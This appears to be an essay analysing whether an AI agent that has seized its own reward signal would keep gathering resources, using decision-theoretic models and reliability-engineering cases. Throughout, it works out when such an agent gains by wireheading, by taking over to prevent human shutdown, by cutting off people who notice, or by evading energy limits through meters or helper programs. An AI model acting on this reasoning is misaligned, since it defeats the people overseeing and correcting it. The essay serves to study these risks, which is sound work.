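If the agent's goal is a large total reward, it might not need to collect that reward over time. It could write an enormous number into the memory cell that stores the total, set its clock forward a billion years, or rewrite its own forecast to predict certain survival. Any of these would be much easier than taking over the universe, and forum users have suggested that an agent willing to tamper with its reward would have no reason to avoid these further changes.

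Whether an edit like this achieves anything depends on exactly what the agent is trying to maximise.

| What the agent maximises | Effect of the edit | Effect of running faster | Reason to protect itself afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored total that the program reads once | Achieves the goal at once | None | None after the reading |
| The number of future steps at which the register reads 1 | None, or fewer steps | More steps per year | Yes |
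| The number of years for which the register reads 1 | None | None | Yes |
| Whatever its forecast will be after the edit | Achieves the goal at once | None | None |

The program doesn't have to store the expected sum of future rewards anywhere. If there is a counter, it only records rewards that have already arrived, so writing a billion into it adds no future rewards. If the agent stops counting reward when its clock reaches a certain date, moving the clock forward leaves less time to collect reward, and the agent would do better to stop the clock.

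Tomasik's distinction is most useful when applied to the forecast. An agent that judges the edit by its present forecast will see that predicting certain survival does not make survival more likely. It might make survival less likely, because an agent convinced that it was safe would stop taking precautions. An agent that judges the edit by the forecast it will have afterwards would go ahead, since by that standard the result is perfect.

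The counter argument does work for some agents. Suppose an agent has learned that only the total in one memory cell matters, and only when the program reads it at the end of a task. The agent can write the maximum there and protect it until the program reads it, and then it has nothing left to do. But if the program will keep reading the cell for a million years, the agent has the same reason to protect it as it had to protect the register.

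An agent that counts steps also has a reason to run faster. If it runs at $f$ steps per year and loses the register at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, then with unlimited energy it can expect $f/\lambda$ steps. Doubling its speed is therefore worth as much as halving the risk, which gives the agent a use for energy besides protection.

With a battery, the gain from speed has a limit. If the stored energy is enough for $N$ steps at any speed, the expected number of steps is

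$$\frac{f}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda N/f}\right).$$

Suppose an agent's battery holds enough energy for a million steps, and the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing the register. At 1,000 steps a year, the battery lasts a thousand years, and the agent can expect about 632,000 steps before it loses the register or runs out of power. At 10,000 steps a year, the battery lasts only a century, but the expected number rises to about 952,000 because the agent uses more of its energy before anything goes wrong. Running even faster brings the number closer to a million but never above it. To get more than a million steps, the agent needs more energy or steps that use less of it. So an agent that counts steps would want a larger battery than the one in empty space that was supposed to satisfy it.

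Tomasik expects something similar of AIs that do not wirehead. He thinks an AI able to take control of Earth's resources would probably spread into space, if only to gather more computing power, protect itself and study how to advance its goals. He considers this likely for a sufficiently intelligent AI with almost any goal, though a goal specific to Earth might be an exception.

One forum user doubted that running faster would take many more resources, and another thought that the agent could raise its step count by redesigning the mechanism that processes the reward. The agent might strip each step down until the program did little more than read the register and go to the next step. If this halved the energy used per step, a given battery would last for twice as many steps, but each additional joule would also power twice as many. A more efficient device therefore gives the agent more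 reason to collect energy, at least until it reaches the end of its horizon.

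## The view that it depends on how the agent counts reward

A comet defence that will probably stand idle for a million years is of little use to an agent that counts only the next ten years of reward, but it is clearly useful to one that counts the whole million. On this view, seizure could lead to either the fortress or the hidden device, depending on how much the agent values distant reward and whether protection carries any penalty under its objective.

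### What a lower hazard is worth

Take a register that pays a reward of 1 per year, with a constant hazard rate of $h$ per year and a discount factor of $\gamma$ per year. The agent collects this year's reward for certain. With probability $1-h$ the register survives to next year, when the agent will be in exactly the position it is in now, and it multiplies the value of that position by $\gamma$. The value $V$ of holding the register is therefore

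$$V = 1 + \gamma(1-h)V, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

In Cohen's comet example, the chance of failure over a million years falls from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$. If those two figures are yearly hazard rates instead, the danger is much greater and the improvement matters more. The table gives the value of the register in years of maximum reward.

| Discount factor per year | Value at a hazard of $10^{-6}$ | Value at a hazard of $10^{-7}$ | Gain |
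|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.9901 | 99.9990 | 0.009 years, or about three days |
| 0.999999 | 500,000 | 909,000 | 409,000 years |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 years |

The agent with a discount factor of 0.99 had almost nothing left to gain. A perfectly safe register would be worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 years, to it, and at the lower hazard the register's value is already within nine hours of that. Anything the agent builds afterwards can add less than nine hours.

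Still, the gain from more protection never reaches zero. A small cut of $\Delta h$ in the hazard raises $V$ by about $\gamma V^2 \Delta h$, which is positive for any agent that cares about the future at all. Even this agent will use every power station on Earth to gain a few more hours, unless doing so means losing something it values. For example, moving the computer to a deeper bunker might mean switching it off for a week. The agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would refuse the move because it would gain only three days, while the agent with a factor of 0.999999 would accept it.

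The passage of time doesn't give the agent a reason to stop either. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 places almost no value today on reward in the year 5000. But when that year comes, it will value reward one year ahead as much as it does now. If a project is worth the resources it takes today, an equally good project will be worth the same resources then.

These examples treat a step as a year, but a program discounts per step, and its steps may be very short. At one step per second, a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 seconds. At the same speed, a horizon of a century would require a discount factor within about three ten-billionths of 1. The discount factor is therefore little help in predicting an agent's behaviour unless one also knows how long its steps take.

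An agent that discounts reward by the step can also run faster instead of building defenses. Suppose its discount factor is 0.999999 per step, its chance of losing its reward register is one in a million per year, and it takes one step a year. Cutting that risk to a tenth raises the register's value from 500,000 steps of reward to 909,000. Running at 1,000 steps a year raises it to 999,000, because the risk per step falls to one in a billion. At a million steps per second, the agent's effective horizon would be one second, so a comet due next year would have almost no effect on its plans until it was too late to do anything. Running faster helps only if the agent can set the pace of its rewards. It gains nothing if an outside clock delivers one reward a day.

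### The price of removing a threat

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, adds a cost to this kind of calculation. In his model, an AI collects a fixed reward at each step while people remain able to shut it down, which they do with probability $p$ per step. It can instead take over, after which nobody can ever switch it off. Taking over means paying a one-off cost $C$ and going without the reward for that step. If the reward is 1 per step, a takeover is worthwhile when

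$$C < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The first term is the value of a guaranteed reward from the next step onwards. The second is the value formula above, with the shutdown risk $p$ in place of $h$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1%, the threshold is $99 - 50.25 = 48.75$, so the AI would sacrifice almost 49 steps of reward to end the risk. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a risk of 10%, it would sacrifice only about 3.7 steps. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a risk of 50%, the threshold is negative, so the AI would turn down a takeover even if it required no other sacrifice, because the one reward it missed would matter more to it than the later rewards it secured.

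Saklakov writes about human overseers, but the algebra is the same whatever ends the rewards. The risk $p$ could be the chance of a comet, a power cut or a worn part, and the takeover could be any project that removes the danger for good. If the agent would miss only one reward by taking on the project, Saklakov shows that it should go ahead when its discount factor is above $(1-\sqrt{p})/(1-p)$. This simplifies to $1/(1+\sqrt{p})$, which means an effective horizon longer than $1 + 1/\sqrt{p}$ steps. The agent has to look more than 11 steps ahead to act on a 1% danger, and more than 1,001 steps ahead to act on a danger of one in a million.

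The model contains only one danger, and the takeover removes it completely. In practice, an agent that had removed the threat from people would still face accidents and failing parts, so it would gain less from the takeover. If a hazard of one in a thousand per step remained afterward, the threshold of 48.75 would fall to about 39.8.

Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability $q$, and that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. In the first example, a takeover with no other drawback is then worthwhile only if $99q > 50.25$, so the AI needs about a 51% chance of winning.

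Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs in roughly this position, which might be able to threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. He argues that a lower chance of winning gives such an AI less reason to fight. Its choice depends on how the expected value of cooperating compares with the values of winning and losing. If nobody can build reliably safe AIs, Shulman suggests building ones that people can satisfy with few resources. He also suggests that people make credible commitments that reduce the difference between what an AI would get by cooperating and by winning.

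For an agent that has seized its register, the discount factor largely determines how big that difference is. Suppose the agent would face a yearly hazard of one in a thousand if it cooperated with people, and none if it defeated them. With a discount factor of 0.99, cooperation is worth 91 years of reward and victory is worth 100, so the agent should fight only if it has at least a 91% chance of winning. With a discount factor of 0.999999, cooperation is worth about 1,000 years and victory is worth a million, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning is enough to justify fighting. To give the second agent as much reason to cooperate as the first, people would have to keep its yearly hazard down to about one in ten million.

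Risk aversion can also discourage an agent from fighting. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion post for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists risk aversion among the preferences that do not lend themselves to ambitious investments. Imagine an agent that can either hide and be sure of 1,000 years of reward, or attack with an even chance of getting 3,000 years or nothing. If it maximises expected years, it attacks, because attacking yields 1,500 on average. If it values the square root of the number of years, hiding scores about 32 and attacking about 27, so it hides. But risk aversion gives the agent no reason to reject safe ways of protecting its reward. An agent that had already won might devote even more resources to its defences if it strongly disliked the chance of losing everything.

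Saklakov also uses earlier theorems about power-seeking to argue that AIs with almost any goal would have reason to prevent their own shutdown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that such theorems make fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals, in particular that it maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards. That limits what the theorems can show about AI in general, but it is much less of a problem here because the agent in this dispute has exactly that objective.

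### A short horizon

Cohen makes an exception to his argument for sufficiently short-sighted agents. On Hear This Idea, he describes the extreme case of a learner that chooses each action to maximise only its next reward. Such a learner has no future reward to defend. He says supervised learning, in which a program learns to give the right label for each example, could count as a case of this.

For an agent with a sharp horizon of $H$ years, cutting an already low yearly hazard by $\Delta h$ gains about $\tfrac{1}{2}H(H-1)\Delta h$ years of reward. The gain grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because the agent is a little more likely to collect the reward in every later year that it counts. If the yearly hazard falls from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, the agent gains about 21 minutes with a ten-year horizon, a day and a half with a hundred-year horizon, and 45 years with a ten-thousand-year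 horizon.

It also matters whether the horizon moves. An agent that stops counting reward on a fixed date has less reason to build anything as the date approaches, and no reason afterwards. An agent that always counts the next ten years will ignore projects that take longer than that to pay off, but it will keep maintaining its defences for as long as it exists, because the end of its horizon is always ten years away.

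An agent with a shorter horizon loses its reason to prepare for comets well before it loses its reason to resist people. Someone who notices the tampering could switch off the computer within hours, so an agent that looks only a week ahead might still lock the doors and cut the phone lines. A short horizon therefore makes it unlikely that the agent would gather resources forever, but people near the computer could still be in danger.

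Developers also have a reason to avoid very short horizons. Cohen describes reinforcement learning as the way to get a program to pursue a long-term goal without just imitating a person. Saklakov notes that a short-sighted agent might be ineffective at long-term tasks. If an agent with a one-day horizon did disappointing work, its owner might try a ten-year horizon, which could be as simple as changing one number.

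### A cap on total reward

Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI that converts large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some apparently harmless goal. John Danaher discusses one of Bostrom's examples in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The AI in the example aims to maximise the "time-discounted integral" of its future reward signal, which is a sum over continuous time that gives later reward less weight. It fixes the signal at its maximum and then takes control of all available resources to serve that goal. Bostrom therefore expects the problem even in an agent that discounts the future. This fits the value formula, in which discounting makes the gain from protection smaller but never zero.

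One response is to cap the total reward the agent values, as well as the reward it can get at each step. Suppose it collects one unit a year and places no value on reward beyond a million units. Until it reaches that total, it has much the same reason to protect its register as an agent with a million-year horizon. After that, it gains nothing from more reward, so it has no reason to add more protection.

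Bostrom replies that the agent would never be certain it had reached its target. His example is an AI that has to make a million paperclips. It has only imperfect evidence of how many it has made, so if it reasons properly, it never gives exactly zero probability to having fallen short. It therefore keeps making paperclips, and might also build a huge computer to look for some obscure way it could have failed.

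How well this carries over to reward depends on where the cap is. If the program keeps a running total and stops choosing actions when the total reaches a million, the agent's doubts about the total make no difference. Bostrom's reply applies if the agent has to estimate the total as it would any other fact about the world. It might then consider whether a cosmic ray had altered its counter. If it saw a one-in-a-billion chance that it had received no reward, continuing would be worth at most a thousandth of a unit of reward. That is enough to keep the agent working if protection has no downside, but even a very small downside would stop it.

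Danaher is unsure what to make of replies that rest on such remote possibilities, although he accepts that Bostrom may be right. The calculation suggests that the dispute is more about whether the agent loses anything by acting on the doubts than about whether they are far-fetched.

*Superintelligence 12* suggests that goals that are easy to achieve, like short horizons, should make investing in infrastructure less attractive than working directly on the goal. That is plausible for an AI that still has direct work to do, such as making paperclips. Once an AI has seized its reward signal, it has no direct work left, so even a slight benefit from protecting the signal makes protection the better choice.

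### Settling for good enough

An agent might instead satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any plan that is likely enough to work without looking for the best one. If the agent needs only a 95% chance of keeping its register, it has a stopping point, because protection beyond that level has no value to it.

That stopping point could still be a long way off, depending on the period the 95% covers. To have a 95% chance of keeping the register for a thousand years, the agent needs a yearly hazard of at most about one in 19,500. For a million years, it needs at most about one in 19.5 million, so a yearly hazard of $10^{-7}$ would be too high.

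The threshold also doesn't rule out excessive plans. A fortress that uses all the world's electricity meets it as well as a hidden device does. Bostrom makes a similar objection, which Danaher summarises by saying there is no guarantee that the AI would reach its 95% in a way people would find natural. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that a satisficer might readily turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser would be very likely to meet the threshold. An agent that considered simple plans first and took the first adequate one would probably choose something modest, but because of the order of its search. Designers would need to understand that order to rely on the agent choosing modest plans.

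Cohen's recommended reading on Hear This Idea includes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer". The designers start with a range of plans they consider fairly safe, such as what a person might do in the same situation, and give each a probability. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected reward and draws one at random from, say, the best 1%. This makes a plan at most a hundred times as likely as it was originally. If a person would try to seize the world's energy supply one time in a billion, the quantilizer would do so at most one time in ten million.

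Seizing the register would not remove this limit, because the limit is in how the program chooses plans, not in the reward. But the limit weakens with repetition. Over ten million independent choices, a risk of one in ten million each time adds up to about 63%. The designers would also have trouble choosing the starting range for an agent that had already seized its register, because nobody knows what a typical person would do to keep a number in a computer at 1 for a million years.

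### Charging for energy

Most of these limits would work much better if the agent were penalized for protecting its signal, but using energy carries no penalty unless the designers add one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, show this in a model where an agent distributes resources among separate regions of the universe and cares only about the regions' final states. Extra resources give the agent more options and take none away, so they can never leave it worse off. It will therefore gather them unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. It may even interfere with a region it doesn't care about to get resources for use elsewhere.

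Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources but doesn't permanently reduce the agent's supply. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first, but the panels eventually produce more than was used to make them. Penalizing the agent's net energy use would therefore not discourage such a plan. To limit how much of the world the agent took over, designers would have to penalize all the energy it captured.

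Seizing the reward signal would cancel any penalty for energy use that was deducted from the reward itself, so the planning program has to subtract the penalty when it compares plans. The agent would then have a reason to keep the penalty if it judged changes to its own program by its present standards, because removing the penalty would lead it to use more energy, which it currently counts as a loss.

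How much energy the agent would take then depends on its discounting and on how effectively energy reduces the hazard. Suppose it already uses one unit of energy for protection and faces a hazard of 1% per year. The planning program applies a one-time deduction of two years of reward for each extra unit. The table shows how many extra units the agent would take if each one halves the hazard, and how many it would take if it has to double its total energy to halve the hazard.

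| Discount factor per year | Extra units if each one halves the hazard | Extra units if halving the hazard takes twice the energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.999999 | 32 | About 60,700 |
| 1 (no discounting) | No limit | No limit |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent stops early in both cases because it soon has nearly all the reward it counts. The more patient agent takes almost two thousand times as much energy in the second case as in the first. Without discounting, the charge has no effect in either case. The first halving of the hazard extends the register's expected life from 100 years to 200, the second extends it to 400, and each later halving adds more than the one before, so a fixed charge of two years per unit can't make the agent stop.

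Even an agent that did not discount would stop adding resources if each unit it used reduced its reward every year. If each unit took away a thousandth of the full yearly reward, 1,000 units would take away all of it, so the agent would always stop before that. When halving the hazard takes twice the energy, the agent would do best with 500 units. It would give up half its reward each year, and its register would last 500 times as long as with one unit.

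In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, one reader proposed a fixed limit on the total energy an AI may use or matter it may move. The limit would "(somehow) include all activity under its control". The reader thought a limit on the rate of use would be more likely to go wrong. But an agent guarding a register would eventually use up a fixed total and leave its computer without power, which might give it a strong reason to look for a way around the limit. A limit on the rate would let a small device run indefinitely.

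Either kind of limit requires the program to track how much energy the agent uses. If the program relies on a meter, the agent might bypass the meter, just as it could block the camera's view of the box. The program would therefore have to predict energy use from its own model of the world. That prediction would also need to include energy used by other programs working for the agent. Otherwise, the agent could keep its own energy use low by setting up a second program to build the fortress.

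## Whether more protection always lowers the risk

Designers would not need to penalize the agent for using energy if extra protection eventually stopped working or began to do harm. Cohen and Hutter assume instead that more energy can always reduce the risk. That is a claim about engineering, and engineers have decades of experience with machines that must almost never fail. Their main method is redundancy, which means giving a machine more parts than it needs so that it keeps working when one breaks. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the method to the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed in 1956 that several identical machines should process the same data and that the majority's answer should count as correct.

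### Copies that fail independently

Suppose the register needs electricity and the agent has $n$ power supplies, any one of which is enough. Each has a chance $q$ of failing in a repair period, the time the agent takes to replace a broken supply. If the failures are independent, meaning one doesn't make another more likely, the chance that every supply fails in the same period is $q^n$. With $q = 0.01$, that chance is one in a million for three supplies and one in 100 million for four, so each extra supply cuts the risk by a factor of 100.

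This arithmetic fits the premise, because another supply always lowers the risk, but it also suggests that the agent would not need many. The chance of losing ten supplies at once would be $10^{-20}$. If a repair takes a day, the agent could expect its electricity to last about twenty million times the present age of the universe.

In practice, complex machines fail more often than calculations like these predict. Downer explains that engineers multiply failure chances because they can't measure very low rates directly. For example, US aviation regulators want each safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, and no laboratory can run a test for that long.

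### Failures that copies share

In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. Volcanic ash had clogged them, and they restarted only when the aircraft sank out of the cloud. The aviation industry had thought the loss of all engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because it defeats several safeguards at once. Downer gives another example from the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The guidance software produced a number too large for its computer, which shut down and handed control to a backup. The backup was identical, so it shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later.

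Suppose each repair period also has a $10^{-7}$ chance that one event destroys all the agent's power supplies. The chance of losing them all in a given period is then about $q^n + 10^{-7}$.

| Power supplies | Chance of losing all of them per period | Expected periods until loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 909,000 |
| 4 | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 9.09 million |
| 5 | $1.001 \times 10^{-7}$ | 9.99 million |
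| 6 | $1.00001 \times 10^{-7}$ | 9.9999 million |
| Any larger number | Just above $10^{-7}$ | Just under 10 million |

The fifth supply adds about 900,000 periods and the sixth about 10,000. All later supplies combined add about 100 periods, however many the agent builds. An agent with four supplies would gain much more by reducing the shared danger, since halving it would add about 7.6 million periods.

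Engineers often estimate shared dangers with the beta-factor model, in which $\beta$ is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, calls this the most basic model of its kind. It assumes that all the components in a group fail together whenever the common cause occurs. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say it has become the de facto standard because the international safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk assessments for nuclear power plants mostly use more detailed models, and that these assessments still treat shared failures as important contributors to the risk.

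The table's figures favor the agent because they make $\beta$ only one in 100,000. If 1% of each supply's failures came from a shared cause, the shared danger would be one in 10,000 per period, and a fourth supply would lower the total risk by less than 1%.

One remedy is to give the copies different designs, so that they have different weaknesses. Downer reports that in experiments this was safer than using identical copies, but less safe than true independence would be. Different designs still have to work in the same surroundings. For example, a 20-pound swan will strain any engine designed for 4-pound birds. An agent could go further and put its power supplies on different continents, or eventually on different planets, but this would take far more energy than building a fifth supply beside the other four.

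Common-cause failures therefore change what the agent would do with its energy, but they don't refute Cohen and Hutter. Their premise requires only that some use of energy still lowers the risk, and reducing the shared danger may do so. Even if nothing could reduce that danger, another copy would still lower the total risk slightly. The agent would have a real stopping point only if the next safeguard made things worse.

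### Safeguards that bring their own dangers

Leave the shared event aside, and suppose instead that each power supply has a one-in-a-billion chance per period of catching fire and destroying the register. The chance of losing the register is then about

$$q^n + n \times 10^{-9}.$$

The total risk is $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ with four supplies, $5.1 \times 10^{-9}$ with five, and $6.0 \times 10^{-9}$ with six, so five is the best number. A sixth supply lowers the chance that all of them fail by less than one in ten billion, but it adds a one-in-a-billion chance of fire. Adding it would shorten the register's expected life from about 196 million periods to 167 million. A thousand supplies would be about as dangerous as three.

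This agent would stop at five even if it valued all future reward equally and nobody charged it for energy. If $r$ is the danger that each unit brings with it, another unit is worth adding only while

$$q^n(1-q) > r.$$

The left side shrinks a hundredfold with each additional supply, so making the supplies safer raises the best number to build very slowly. If the agent made each supply a hundred times less likely to catch fire, it should build six instead of five.

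However, an agent that stops at five power supplies might still put a great deal of energy into fireproofing them or moving them further from the register. The example shows only that more of the same protection can do harm, not that every possible use of energy would.

Downer uses an imaginary aircraft to make a similar point. The aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With a single engine, the chance of disaster is 10%. With two it falls to 2.8%, but with four it rises to 3.9%, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. Boeing argued on the same grounds, with very different numbers, that its 777 was safer with two engines.

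Extra safety equipment has also caused real accidents. In October 1966, two fuel elements partly melted in the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that late in the design somebody worried that molten fuel from a meltdown might collect at the bottom of the reactor vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers added six metal guides to spread the fuel out, and covered them with zirconium liners to protect them from heat. Two of the liners came loose, and the coolant carried them up to the core, where they blocked the flow and caused the fuel to melt. Workers later decided that the guides served no useful safety function and removed them.

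The sociologist Charles Perrow used this accident to argue that redundant safety devices make complicated machines harder to understand and can directly cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find that argument compelling but object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, or separate systems so that trouble in one doesn't spread. These methods are often cheaper and more effective than redundancy.

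Their objection only partly helps Cohen and Hutter. It suggests that an agent with the best number of backups could still make its register safer, but many of the ways to do this require fewer parts and less stored energy. An agent that used them might build something more like the hidden device than the fortress.

### Guards, helpers and inspectors

The agent's defenses would need something to run them, and the agent could lose its register to those guards. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, recall that officials added security staff at Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's residence in 1984 after a series of death threats. Two of her guards, one of them recently added, then assassinated her. In one database of thefts by insiders at guarded sites, guards were responsible for 41%. The figure leaves out thefts that guards prevented, so it doesn't show that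 fewer guards would have made the sites safer, but it does show that guards can account for much of the remaining risk.

Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards for nuclear sites could make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of this in *How a System Backfires*. As managers hired guards, security improved at first, but it fell before reaching the level they wanted because terrorists could infiltrate a larger force more easily. The managers responded by hiring more guards, which made the problem worse. The result depends on assuming that the managers' capacity to supervise guards never grows, and Ghaffarzadegan had no real security data to test the model against. He notes that one critic thinks Sagan exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy.

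An agent would have more control over its helpers than a government has over its guards, because it could write their programs. But it would have much the same problem its own designers had, since a helper clever enough to deal with unexpected threats might also find a reason to disobey. Suppose each helper has a one-in-a-million chance per year of turning against the agent and succeeding. A hundred helpers would add a danger of about one in 10,000 per year, so they would be worth having only if they removed a larger danger than that.

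If the agent made its helpers identical, it could check one design thoroughly, but a single flaw could turn them all against it at once. If it made them different, it would have many designs to check. It could avoid some of the risk by relying on simple defenses, such as walls and automatic pumps, which can break but can't turn against it. These would be less useful against a clever opponent, but once the agent had defeated its opponents, it would mostly need protection from accidents.

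A larger defence would also be a larger target, because another AI could see it from further away and falling debris would be more likely to hit it. These dangers matter less if the agent can spread its defences out, so that losing part of them leaves the register unharmed.

It is also difficult to check that everything works. Rushby's *What FM can offer DFCS Design* describes flight tests of an experimental F-16 fighter with three flight computers. Its designers chose not to synchronise the computers because they believed this would let lightning or electrical interference disable all three at once. On one flight, small differences in timing and sensor readings led each computer to declare the others faulty, although no hardware had failed. The pilot flew home on a single computer. The designers' protection against a common-cause failure had created a new way for the computers to fail.

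Rushby also lists the sources of failure identified by participants in a 1988 NASA workshop on flight controls. They had never seen several independent faults bring down a system. They had sometimes seen a single fault do it, and they suspected that the most common problem was one fault setting off another. This is partly because redundancy deals well with independent faults but not with the other kinds. An agent that kept adding copies would be protecting itself against a danger it had already almost removed.

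The agent would also struggle to find out when to stop. If each power supply has a one-in-a-billion chance of catching fire in each period, the agent would on average have to watch a thousand supplies for a million periods to see one fire. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that a design flaw raises each supply's risk to one in a million. Its estimate of each supply's risk then rises from $10^{-9}$ to about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, and the best number of supplies falls from five to four. Such doubts would make a careful agent build less, but they would also give it a reason to run more tests, which use energy too.

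### Energy held in reserve

One could accept all this and still expect the agent to keep gathering resources. Once it should stop building defenses, it could store the surplus, study possible threats and prepare for dangers nobody has thought of. At worst, it seems, it would have energy it never used.

A reserve of unused energy can itself be dangerous. Downer points out that anything containing a large amount of energy can spread damage when it fails. Several airliners have crashed because their fuel tanks exploded, including a Boeing 707 in Maryland in 1963, after lightning ignited a tank. Moisture and vibration can also break idle equipment without anyone noticing. The agent would therefore have to inspect its reserve regularly, maintain it and guard it.

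Fuel is still a different case from a spare part, because the agent will eventually burn it. A sixth power supply is useful only if five others break at once, whereas another year's fuel buys another year of running time if the register survives long enough to use it. Suppose the agent begins with $T$ years of fuel and can't get more. Each year's worth in store has a chance $b$ per year of exploding and destroying the register, and there are no other dangers. The stock shrinks as the agent burns it, so the expected running time is

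$$\int_0^T e^{-b\,(Tt - t^2/2)}\,dt.$$

If $b$ is one in a billion, the best stock is about 41,000 years of fuel, and the agent can expect to run for about 24,000 years. Doubling the stock would cut the expected running time to about 15,000 years, because a bigger stock is more dangerous in the early years. Making storage a hundred times safer would increase the best stock tenfold, while making the power supplies a hundred times safer increased their best number only from five to six. Large reserves are therefore a much better argument for continued gathering than extra backups, but they too have a limit as long as storage carries some risk.

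The agent could reduce that risk by keeping its fuel far away and bringing in a little at a time. Or it could leave uranium ore in the ground and mine it only as fast as it used it. It would have a reason to collect fuel earlier if somebody else might take it. Sunlight can't be left for later in this way, because any that the agent doesn't collect when it arrives is lost.

Studying threats adds less danger than storing fuel. A telescope on a distant mountain is unlikely to harm a register in a bunker, and knowledge can protect the register better than more equipment. Research on volcanic ash before 1982 would have helped the passengers over the Indian Ocean more than a fifth engine. But some research is dangerous, such as growing new viruses to find out what they do. Heylighen (2026) also argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in subjects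 like weather, markets and societies, where reliable information is limited. That would slow the agent's progress without ending it.

An agent could also prepare for unknown dangers. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship. The equivalent for the agent would be a second site that could take over no matter what destroyed the first. But a lifeboat is useful because passengers can get into it, and it might not be possible to move a reward register to the second site.

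### What the agent could copy

If the agent believes that reward is the value of one particular memory cell, a second cell holding a 1 gives it no reward. It can duplicate the power supply, the cooling and the walls, but they all protect that one cell. Even after the agent has dealt with every outside danger, the risk of a fault inside the cell remains.

The agent might instead believe that reward is whatever value its program reads, whichever cell it comes from. It could test this much as it tested the box and the camera, by writing a 0 in the old cell and a 1 in a new one, then connecting the program to the new cell for a single step. The program would record a reward of 1, so the agent should conclude that reward doesn't depend on which cell holds the value. It could then replace worn cells, or store the value in several cells and have the program use the majority value.

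That would protect the agent against a faulty cell, but the program would still need a machine to run on, and copying the whole program is harder to justify. If a second machine runs a copy with its register at 1 while the original's register reads 0, the original records a 0. From this, the original can learn that the copy's reward is not its own while both are running. It can't learn what would happen if somebody destroyed it and the copy carried on, because that test would destroy the machine that was meant to learn from it.

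An agent deciding whether to build a complete copy would therefore have to rely on its initial beliefs. Let $s$ be the probability it assigns to a surviving copy's reward counting as its own. If $h$ is the chance of losing the original in a given period, the agent's estimate of its risk in that period can't fall below $(1-s)h$, however many copies it builds. With $s = 0.9$, copies can reduce that estimate to a tenth of $h$ at best. The doubt about whether copies count acts like a common-cause failure, because if one copy's reward doesn't count, no other copy's does either.

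The choice between a fortress and a hidden device depends partly on whether the agent accepts copies in place of the original. An agent that does could scatter thousands of small machines and defend none heavily. An agent that cares about one original machine has to defend it where it stands or move it somewhere safer. Ring and Orseau's survival agent might be either kind, depending on whether its original code still counts as the original when it runs on another machine.

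More memory could also be valuable for a reason unrelated to safety. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* lists the possibility of a machine turning all the matter in the universe into memory to store an ever larger number as its reward. This would make sense for an agent whose reward had no ceiling, because each extra binary digit roughly doubles the largest number it can store, but an agent whose reward was capped at 1 would need only one digit to store the maximum.

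### A list of dangers with no end

Heylighen doubts that any AI could carry out a plan like the fortress. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to its goal would need a list of everything that might go wrong, and his includes hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds, software bugs, meteorites and quantum fluctuations. It would have to find the best remedy for each in every circumstance, then work out how the remedies affect one another. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust, and replacing the metal with concrete brings concrete rot. Heylighen concludes that no agent, however intelligent, can ever remove all possible obstacles, and that scenarios which depend on doing so are astronomically implausible.

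Cohen and Hutter never said that the agent would finish the list of dangers, though he is probably right that nobody could. If each remedy makes the register a little safer, an endless list means the agent always has more to do, and it can start before it knows the whole list.

The termites are a better argument than the length of the list. If removing a danger always created a new one a tenth as large, three remedies would leave the agent with a thousandth of the original danger, and each further remedy would still help. But side effects need not shrink along with the dangers. A steel beam rusts about as much whether it guards against a yearly event or one that happens every million years. As the agent turns to rarer dangers, each remedy helps less but has about the same side effects, so at some point the next remedy does more harm than good, which is also why the best number of power supplies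 was five.

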